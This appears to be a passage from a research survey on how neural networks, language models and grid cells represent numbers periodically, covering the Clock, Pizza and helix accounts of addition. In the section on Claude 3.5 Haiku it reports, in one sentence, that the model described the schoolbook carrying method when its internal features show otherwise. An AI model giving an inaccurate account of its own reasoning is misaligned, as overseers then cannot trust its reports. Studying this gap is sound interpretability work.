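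Four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different random starting points settled on three or four frequencies each, including 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that a handful is usually enough. Suppose a network uses m frequencies picked at random for a modulus of n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

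m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead above 0.1m when the modulus is 113, and six are enough when it is 1,130. In trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with a single frequency were rare and occurred only at extreme training settings. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding table don't fit this pattern. They learn every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

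### Removing the circles

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the trained network and measuring its loss. The loss is 0 when the network is certain of the right answer and 4.73 when it gives all 113 answers equal probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the neurons' cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b) terms | 0.00000006 |
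| Remove all output frequencies except the five | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten neuron directions that the output matrix reads | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are the cosine and sine for each of the five frequencies. They are both sufficient and necessary for the task, because the network did better with only these directions and worse than guessing without them. Removing any one of the five frequencies noticeably raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

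The pattern holds in other networks. In the four networks with different starting points, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it. Riemenschneider and Frank analysed 100 bilingual networks trained on different mixtures of tasks. In every network, removing the relevant Fourier directions reduced accuracy by at least 96 percentage points. This evidence is far stronger than the evidence for most claims about number codes, because the experimenters tested the effects of removing the circles and of removing everything else.

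The network also developed a partly working circular code well before its accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Nanda and colleagues calculated the loss at each stage of training using only the five final frequencies. This loss began to fall between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the ordinary loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Accuracy on these pairs jumped only later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorized.

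These ablations show that the network depends on a few frequencies and on quantities that vary with a + b. They are weaker evidence about how the network combines the circles for a and b into the circle for their sum.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found a second way that networks can do modular addition. They trained transformers to add mod 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which always gives a and b equal weight. Constant attention can't carry out the multiplication described above, but both kinds of network learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy.

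With constant attention, the network averages the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between a and b on each circle. This point lies inside the circle, hence the name Pizza:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference.

For 7 + 5 mod 10, the midpoint between the points at 252° and 180° lies at 216°, 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge. For 8 + 4, the midpoint is also at 216°, but only 0.31 of the way out. For 1 + 1, it is on the edge at 36°. The three midpoints fall on one line through the centre because 36° and 216° are opposite. Doubling either angle gives 72°, the position of 2, which is the answer to all three sums.

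The network can double an angle t by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for these neurons, which compute ReLU, a function that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) gives |x|. The final score for each answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

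This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Mod 10, the numbers 7 and 2 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 1 is also the centre, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish 7 + 2 = 9 from 6 + 1 = 7. No two numbers are exactly opposite mod 59, but the most nearly opposite pairs have midpoints less than 3 per cent of the radius from the centre, where a little noise can change the answer.

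Using several circles also solves this problem, because numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, that network reached 91.4 per cent and a network with ordinary attention reached 100 per cent.

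The researchers used three tests to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to a's embedding affects an output score in the same way as a small change to b's. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so Pizza should score near 1. In Clock, the effect of changing a depends on where b is. The networks with constant and ordinary attention scored 0.99 and 0.33.
- Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for Pizza. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.
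- The researchers also fitted both formulas to the output scores of the constant-attention network after isolating one circle. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

They then varied how much of the ordinary attention the network kept, from none to all. With little attention, most networks with circular embeddings scored as Pizza, and as attention increased, they switched quite abruptly to Clock. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher level of attention. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

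The well-understood circular solution describes only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. By a strict criterion, 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. The researchers left these networks largely unexplained.

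### Are they different algorithms?

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that on artificial data generated by either the Clock or the Pizza formula, the other formula's terms explain 81 per cent of the variance. This figure follows from the Pizza factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2, so a constant in its place captures (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or 0.81. A good fit to the Clock formula therefore doesn't rule out Pizza unless it is well above 81 per cent. Nanda and colleagues' fit was 95 per cent, so their network's outputs were closer to Clock than a pure Pizza network's would be.

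Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They looked at the inputs to the neurons, before ReLU, where the two algorithms should already differ. If attention has added the angles, all pairs with the same sum share one point and the points form a circle, whereas if it has averaged the embeddings, the points fill a disc.

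They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own Clock network and applied PCA to a group of neurons that shared a frequency. Two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as in the Pizza network. Networks that simply add the two embeddings also gave a disc. A network that receives the embeddings side by side gave a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two independent angles specify each position, here those of a and b.

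Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain these shapes by modelling a neuron's input as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). The points fill a disc when the two phases φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, and form a torus when the phases are independent. No choice in between gives a Clock circle at this stage. They conclude from this and a survey of hundreds of trained networks that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

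Nanda and colleagues had earlier found products of sines and cosines in the neurons' outputs, after ReLU. These products don't show which layer did the multiplication, because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates them even if the attention layer hasn't multiplied anything.

Still, the evidence is too limited to support the claim that Clock never occurs. The survey researchers trained all their networks to add mod 59, using 90 per cent of pairs and very light weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30 per cent and heavy weight decay. The survey researchers also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a term that depends on the sum, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak multiplier. They also found a difference in gradient symmetricity between networks with ordinary and constant attention that they call very strong, although the two groups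 overlap.

If the disc were exact, the ordinary network's high distance irrelevance would also be hard to explain. If we ignore the neurons' constant offsets, ReLU preserves scale, so halving a midpoint's distance from the centre would halve the neurons' outputs. The scores on each circle would then depend on a − b, as in Pizza. Either small departures from the disc affect the output considerably, or the mixture of several circles hides the dependence on a − b.

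A high distance irrelevance doesn't identify a Clock either, because the networks with a torus also had high values even though they didn't add the angles before the neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports values from 0.976 to 0.990 in its networks trained mod 31. Those values are on the Clock side of Zhong and colleagues' scale, but they alone don't show whether the networks have a Clock or a torus.

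He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how networks without attention can double the angle. They trained networks with 512 neurons on addition mod 23. Each neuron's input weights followed a cosine of one frequency with some phase φ, and its output weights followed a cosine of the same frequency with phase 2φ. The algebra is simplest for neurons that square their input, the case He and colleagues mainly analyse mathematically:

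[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² = 2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

Squaring doubles the phase, and the output weights have the same doubled phase. Each neuron also adds an unwanted term that depends on its own φ. These terms cancel when the phases are spread evenly around the circle, which He and colleagues describe as a majority vote. The sum over neurons is then proportional to cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is similar to the Pizza formula.

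Adding this expression over all 11 frequencies gives a high peak at the right answer and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 7 + 5, the highest peak is at 12 and the lower peaks are at 14 and 10, so the network still outputs 12. These lower peaks are a different weakness from that of a single Pizza circle.

McCracken and colleagues unify the algorithms at a more abstract level. In their account, each neuron responds when the answer lies within a certain stretch of its circle, and the network finds the number that lies in the active stretches of all its circles. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders together identify a number. This description fits Clock, Pizza and simpler networks, but it doesn't specify how a network computes the stretches. McCracken and colleagues say that Pizza and Clock circuits could do so very differently.

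It is therefore well established that these networks use circles to compute their answers, at least where the embeddings are circular. Whether attention ever does most of the angle addition remains open. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a strong case that it does not in Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks, but they did not test the original mod 113 network. In 2026, Riemenschneider and Frank still described that standard set-up as Clock, while noting that other set-ups may produce other algorithms.

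### Residues and the position of a rat

Because 113 is prime, each circle in a network trained mod 113 gives every number from 0 to 112 its own point, so the circles don't strictly represent residues modulo a smaller number. At frequency 14, for example, 0 and 8 are close together but distinct. With a modulus of 66, frequency 11 has a period of exactly 6, so 0, 6 and 12 share a point. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained mod 66 favour such frequencies, though they often learned only one, alongside others that don't divide 66 evenly. A Fourier peak at a given period also doesn't guarantee that a probe can separate the residues.

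A true residue code uses several short periods to cover a long range. With periods 3, 4 and 5, each position has three remainders:

| Position | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positions 1, 13 and 37 have the same remainders mod 3 and mod 4 but different remainders mod 5. No two positions from 0 to 59 have the same three remainders, and at 60 the sequence starts again. Twelve signals, one for each possible remainder, can therefore distinguish 60 positions. Adding a circle of period 7 would raise the total to 19 signals and 420 positions.

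Grid cells may use this principle to represent location. A grid cell fires at many places in a room, which form a triangular lattice. In 2005, Hafting and colleagues described such cells in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. The cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. In 2012, Stensola and colleagues reported that spacing increases from one module to the next by a factor of about 1.4.

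A module's activity therefore indicates where the animal is within one repeat of the lattice, but not which repeat it is in. Along a corridor, one phase specifies the position within a repeat, and the possible phases form a circle. Specifying it on a floor takes two phases, so the module's possible states should form a torus.

Gardner and colleagues confirmed this in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022). They recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and used topological data analysis, which counts the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in a cloud of points. The activity of individual modules had one piece, two independent loops and one cavity, as a torus does. Each position on the torus matched positions in the room, and each cell fired mainly in one region of the torus.

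The torus and the cells' positions on it persisted when the rats moved to another environment, and even when they slept. The persistence during sleep is the strongest evidence that the torus comes from the network itself, because a sleeping rat isn't moving through an environment. It supports models in which connections between grid cells allow only a periodic family of activity patterns. However, each torus describes only one module, and a residue code also requires the brain to combine modules.

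Fiete, Burak and Brookings proposed such a combination in 2008, in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*. Real lattice spacings aren't whole numbers, but the phases across modules can still identify locations over a range far greater than any one spacing. The code is also simple to update. If a rat at position 37 in the example moves 8 steps forward, each module adds 8 to its own phase, which gives the remainders for 45. Unlike decimal addition, this requires no carrying from one module to another.

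The main objection is that small errors have large effects. If the period-5 module slips by one, from 2 to 3, the position changes from 37 to 13. Fiete and colleagues suggest that spare capacity could correct such errors. If the rat only visits positions 0 to 11, most combinations of remainders match none of those positions, so the appearance of one indicates an error. This protection sacrifices much of the range that makes the code attractive.

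A nested code would avoid the problem. In 2015 Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian argued that the module with the largest spacing covers the whole range and that modules with successively smaller spacings refine the estimate, much as a minute hand refines the reading of an hour hand. Their theory predicts that neighbouring spacings differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, a range that includes the measured value. The rival proposals differ on whether the brain can identify locations beyond its largest spacing. Recordings in small enclosures can't settle this, because the largest lattice may hardly repeat there.

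### Looking for a periodic number code in brains

Nobody appears to have found a comparable code for number in brains. The closest evidence is that grid cells respond to more than location. Aronov, Nevers and Tank reported in 2017 that when rats used a joystick to change the pitch of a sound, some of their entorhinal neurons, including grid cells, fired at particular pitches. Pitch is a quantity, but firing at particular pitches is not the same as representing pitch by a set of residues.

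The number neurons that Nieder and others recorded each have one preferred number, or responses that only rise or only fall as the number increases. A residue neuron would have several peaks, for example at 3, 13 and 23. Most of the recordings could not have revealed such a pattern, since they used numbers from 1 to 5 or 0 to 9. Nieder and Merten used numbers from 1 to 30, enough for three cycles of ten, and described single preferred numbers. But monkeys that match sets of dots have no reason to group 7 with 17. Recordings from adults adding two-digit numerals would be a better test, because they have to use the units digits.

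## The helix reported in language models that add

An older helix describes musical pitch. Shepard (1982), in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, argued that a straight scale explains why tones close in frequency sound alike, but not why listeners also hear tones separated by certain intervals, such as the octave, as related. On a helix that turns once per octave, each C lies directly above the C below it. Acoustics Today (2010) traces the idea back at least to Drobisch in the mid-nineteenth century. The shape may partly come from the sounds themselves, since *Learning the helix topology of musical pitch* (2019) recovers it from correlations between frequency bands in unlabelled audio. Regev, Nelken and Deouell (2019), in *Evidence for linear but not helical automatic representation of pitch*, tested whether the human auditory system automatically represents both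 pitch height and chroma, a note's position within the octave. They trained musicians to classify tones from four octaves by chroma, then measured a brain response that marks the automatic detection of a change while the same people listened passively. Changes in pitch height produced the response, but changes in the chroma of pure tones did not, even in musicians who had classified them perfectly. The response also appeared when the chroma of complex tones changed, but this might be because complex tones an octave apart share overtones. The researchers conclude that the brain represents height without attention, while chroma may require attention and working memory.

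Kantamneni and Tegmark report a helix for numbers in three open language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. All three models treat every number and answer in these problems as a single token, so they answer in one step. Llama solved 98.0 per cent of the problems, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did most of their detailed analysis on GPT-J, because its neurons have a simpler design than Llama's.

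### Fitting the curve

The fit reverses the usual linear probe, using a regression to predict the activation from the number. The formula is

h(a) = C · (a, cos 2πa/2, sin 2πa/2, cos 2πa/5, sin 2πa/5, cos 2πa/10, sin 2πa/10, cos 2πa/100, sin 2πa/100)

The nine functions in brackets are the linear term and a cosine and sine for each of the four circles. The matrix C gives each function a direction in activation space, so the helix can have any tilt or stretch. One of the nine, sin πa, is zero for every whole number a, so the "circle" with period 2 is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

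Before fitting, the researchers used PCA to reduce the activations at the token for a to 100 dimensions, and afterwards they mapped the result back to the full space. The reduction loses no information at that token, because there are only 100 different activations to fit. The models process text from left to right, so the activation at a can't depend on b, and the instruction before a is always the same.

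A good fit of nine functions to 100 points could partly reflect chance, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for this. They fitted the helix to 80 per cent of the numbers and tested patching on the rest. The helix and a fit with only the circles both still did better than principal components. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix no longer helped the model reach the answer. They also fitted a helix with only the period of 100, leaving out every number ending in 3. The omitted numbers landed roughly where the curve predicted, with 93 between 89 and 95.

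The choice of periods is less certain than the fit. The Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's activations has a peak at period 2 for the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, but not when 360 is added. An odd number of points can't contain a whole number of two-step cycles, so this may be an artefact of the transform. Kantamneni and Tegmark keep the period because it improves the patching results described next.

### Patching in the fitted curve

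To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a problem a′ + b and replaced the activation at a′ with the fitted point for a different number, a. They then measured how much the score of the answer a + b rose, averaged over 100 pairs of problems. For comparison, they patched in the real activation for a and three other approximations of it:

- the real activation's first nine principal components
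- the four circles without the linear term
- a polynomial with terms from a to a⁹

The table gives each method's largest effect at any layer. The last five rows show results from the same test on other tasks, where a//5 means a divided by 5 with the remainder dropped.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
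| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a//5 | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86 per cent of the effect of the real activation. It also outperforms the principal components. This is a demanding comparison because principal components keep each number's actual position along the directions of greatest spread, including any quirks, whereas the helix places every number by formula.

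Deleting the helix's few dimensions from GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional activation hurt performance about as much as deleting the entire activation. The helix is therefore close to sufficient for addition, and the dimensions it occupies are necessary.

The linear term contributes little to the effect of patching in the helix. Adding it to the circles raises the effect from 6.83 to 7.21. Odds grow exponentially with scores, so if the scores of other answers stayed the same, patching in the helix would multiply the odds of the right answer by about 1,350, and the linear term would account for a factor of only 1.5.

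However, this comparison understates the role of magnitude, because the circle with period 100 goes round only once between 0 and 99. Over that range, a regression on the four circles explains 62 per cent of the variance in a itself, nearly all of it through the period-100 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the directions of the linear term and the period-100 sine overlap. In Pythia, the most effective single-circle helix had period 100. The gain of 0.38 therefore measures what a line adds when the circles already encode rough size.

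The polynomial better shows how much magnitude alone can account for. It can curve, so it fits at least as well as a straight line, but nine powers of *a* can't reproduce a pattern that repeats every two, five or ten numbers. It has 37 per cent of the effect of the real activation. A single magnitude direction would probably do no better, so it captures a minor part of what GPT-J uses to add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a line is too imprecise for addition. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and then added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on this line. For answers below 100, the number nearest the resulting position was correct less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

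The low accuracy follows from the R². The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833, so an R² of 0.997 leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If two numbers have independent errors of that size, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the sum is within half a unit of the right answer about 18 per cent of the time. On a circle with period 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so the same small error in the activation may not change the digit. This makes circles a plausible safeguard against noise, though the researchers call the test preliminary. A network could also reduce the noise by combining several linear readings.

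### Where the helix falls short

On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, the helix does worse than the principal components. The gap is largest for multiplication, where the helix scores 5.16 and the principal components 6.65. Solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to repeat a, yet the helix has just 68 per cent of the effect of the real activation. The nine functions evidently leave out some of the information about a number that GPT-J's activations contain. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that there may be further structure and limit their claim about the helix to addition.

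The results for integer division also fit the idea that different tasks use different parts of the code. Numbers with the same value of a//5 are neighbours on the number line, so the task depends on magnitude. The polynomial does as well as the helix on this task.

The parity task shows a weakness in the measure. A ninth-degree polynomial can't alternate between odd and even a hundred times, but it has 90 per cent of the effect of the real activation when the task is to compute a mod 2. The measure is the rise in the right answer's score, without subtracting the scores of wrong answers, so a patch that raised the scores of 0 and 1 equally would look successful. This is a smaller problem for addition, where the polynomial does poorly, but accuracy after patching would have been a more convincing test.

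### The proposed Clock, layer by layer

The Clock algorithm, which researchers first proposed for small networks trained on modular addition, adds two numbers by adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does this with its helices, in four steps spread over its 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27):

1. The model places a and b on helices at their own tokens. The fit improves sharply across the first layer, so the embedding table alone doesn't provide a good helix.
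2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The neurons in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the answer.

The evidence for the second step is that patching 20 of the 448 heads at the last token has 84 per cent of the effect of patching them all. The researchers classified 11 of the 20 as carrying the helices for a and b, and five, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, as sending the a + b helix to the output. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both and may help to compute the sum.

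For the third and fourth steps, they separated each layer's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. Layers 14 to 18 affected the output mostly through later layers, and the a + b helix fit their outputs increasingly well. From layer 19 on, the fit got worse and more of the output went directly to the answer scores. At some layers, nine functions of a + b restored more of the answer than 27 principal components of the activation.

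The researchers then examined 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of the total. GPT-J could solve 80 per cent of the problems with all other neurons fixed at their averages. The researchers fitted a formula to each neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum it computes before applying its non-linear function. The formula has a linear term and four waves for each of a, b and a + b, which makes 27 adjustable values per neuron. Replacing the real preactivations with the fitted ones preserved about 75 per cent of the performance. The terms in a and b dominated in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in a + b dominated in later layers.

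These results locate the addition in layers 14 to 18 but don't show how the neurons there perform it. Attention can add the linear terms by copying the positions of a and b to the same place. On the circles, however, adding the points for a and b gives twice their midpoint, which the network still has to convert into the point for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the angle formulas, but say they were "unable to isolate this computation in the model".

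Without that step, the evidence doesn't justify the name "Clock". Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the a + b helix as the crux of the algorithm, and its presence as compelling evidence that all three models use it. But the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint, also produces an answer on circles, and so would a lookup table that wrote its results in that format. It is also uncertain whether the answer forms a helix, since later work found other shapes that fit better at that position. The evidence is weaker still for Llama, the most accurate of the three models. The helix for a describes its inputs well, but the helix for a + b has less effect at the last token than it does in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use modified algorithms because its neurons are gated, meaning each multiplies two weighted sums. Gating could equally favour the Clock, though, because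 the angle formulas require multiplying two readings.

GPT-J's mistakes suggest that it handles the units digit separately from the size of the answer. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7 per cent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 per cent of the time. The low answers were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10, so a failure to carry the ten probably doesn't explain them. The researchers instead attribute the errors to the final step, in which the model scores possible answers. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers that are off by 10 also score highly. The scores also tend to favour smaller numbers, which makes the low answers more common.

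### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier given a different account of how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B do arithmetic. They argue that the models combine many simple rules, each of which favours a set of plausible answers, rather than following a single algorithm. Their detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

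The overall circuit is similar to the one in GPT-J. A few attention heads copy the operands to the last token, and neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. A linear classifier could read the correct answer at the last token only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on each operation.

Nikankin and colleagues describe those neurons differently. They plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and found recognizable patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so it is active for 226 − 68 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when an operand is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer.

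An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. A neuron qualified if more than 60 per cent of the relevant problems overlapped, which is a fairly loose criterion. The researchers also chose the types themselves after looking at the patterns, which they acknowledge is a source of bias.

Their ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 per cent, from a baseline of 95 per cent, and reduced it less on other problems. The researchers also selected neurons for each problem using only its operands and correct answer. In Pythia, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much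 less.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. One might expect fewer if the model relied on a collection of rules and failed when too few of them covered a problem. The matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems Llama got wrong. This is compatible with a bag of heuristics, but also with a noisy algorithm.

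### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of millions of features, only a few hundred of which are active at any token. Most of these features are easier to interpret than neurons. They then followed the influence of each active feature through to the answer.

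Researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two main paths. One computes the units digit exactly: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The other estimates the size of the answer, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to give a sum near 92. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the features.

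The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the activity of selected features. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, Claude's output became 98. This changed the units digit but not the estimate of size. Suppressing the feature for a 9 gave 91, which has no obvious explanation, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits.

The combination feature for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

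The model needs such combinations as an intermediate step because a feature that only checks whether one contribution from a plus one from b is above zero cannot single out a sum such as 5. To detect 5, the feature has to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The four contributions in those two problems are the same four as in 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the first two totals are positive, at least one of the other two must be as well. The feature will therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

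The main reservation is that these features belong to the substitute, which reproduces Claude only approximately, with a normalized error of about 22 per cent in its outputs. The suppression experiments on Claude itself give the account some independent support, but the features may not be the only or simplest way to divide up the computation.

### One mechanism or several

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the same neurons at different points. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to each neuron's input, before the non-linear function. Nikankin and colleagues classified the output, which can look like a rule even when the input is a wave.

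For example, suppose a neuron's input is a wave with period 10 that peaks for sums ending in 5. The input is 1 for those sums, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6 and 0.31 for sums ending in 3 or 7. If the neuron is active only when its input exceeds 0.9, it responds only to sums ending in 5. The combination features in Claude could arise in the same way. A wave in a that peaks at 6 and a wave in b that peaks at 9 add up to 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and to at most 1.81 otherwise. A threshold of 1.9 would make the feature active only for that pair of endings.

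On this reading, the rules describe the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The input numbers are represented on circles, neurons respond to particular regions of those circles, and their combined output represents the answer on circles again, so the model doesn't need to rotate or multiply anything. The neurons in small modular addition networks can work in a similar way.

The strongest evidence that the two descriptions can apply to the same neurons comes from Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that compute sums. The neurons form groups, one for each period. Each neuron is active for sums that repeat at its group's period, as a heuristic neuron would be, and writes to the plane in which the model represents the circle of that period. Twenty-eight neurons are too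 few for a complete table of digit pairs, which would need 55 entries even if order didn't matter, so each neuron probably covers a broad range of combinations.

Feucht and colleagues also showed that the sum exists in decimal form even when the question isn't about numbers. They took the activation from the prompt "six months after August", restricted it to the few dimensions that carry the result, and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. Llama never named a month. It tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month. Sometimes it answered 114, an error one would expect if the model used circles whose periods all divide 100, because 14 and 114 share a point on each circle.

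To steer the answer by moving the activation around these circles, the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold. They take this as a sign that changing the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Their experiments therefore establish that Llama uses periodic features of the sum, but leave open whether it also uses other features.

The accounts conflict over how much lies outside the helix. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism. In Claude, some of the important features respond to numbers that start with a particular digit, and the Anthropic researchers say that waves of the kind Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted can't describe these. In support of this, the nine functions of the helix explain only about 22 per cent of the variance in a feature that is on from 50 to 59 and off for all other numbers below 100. The periods of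 2, 5 and 10 contribute nothing, since a block of ten numbers contains complete cycles of each. Applying a threshold to the period-100 wave could still produce such a block, so the feature's input might lie on the helix even though its output doesn't.

To decide between the two descriptions, researchers could test both on the same neurons and the same problems. They could replace each neuron's output first with its best-fitting rule and then with a thresholded combination of waves, using the same number of adjustable values for each, and see which version of the model adds more accurately. The existing figures can't be compared directly, because the 75 per cent for GPT-J is a share of performance with fitted inputs, while the 91 per cent for Llama 3 8B is a share of neurons that met a criterion.

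## Line, logarithm or digit circles

The helix studies examined what a language model does with numbers while it adds them. Other researchers have studied more generally how a model's activations change as a number grows, and have variously concluded that models encode numbers linearly, on a logarithmic scale, or as separate digits on circles. Researchers have described one open model, Mistral 7B, in all three ways. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different numbers, trained their probes to predict different quantities and scored the probes differently.

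### A linear probe for the logarithm

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained probes on Mistral 7B and on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used 1,000 addition problems for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. At each layer, they fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large weights) to the activation at a number's last digit. The regression predicted log₂ n rather than the number n itself because the values covered such a wide range.

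"Linear" therefore describes the probe, not the scale: the probe gives log₂ n as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so position along its direction grows with the logarithm of the number. Zhu and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, and it did no better. This supports a linear readout of the logarithm, but it can't show whether a linear or a logarithmic scale fits better, because no probe was trained to predict n itself.

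The probes had a high R² at every layer, which is easy to achieve over such a wide range. A probe that detected only how many digits a number has, and always predicted the average logarithm for that length, would have an R² of 0.99 if the numbers were spread evenly within each length. Its typical error would still be a factor of 1.8. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions did fall into horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 they followed the true values closely, but at every layer fewer than half of the probes' estimates were within 1 per cent of the number.

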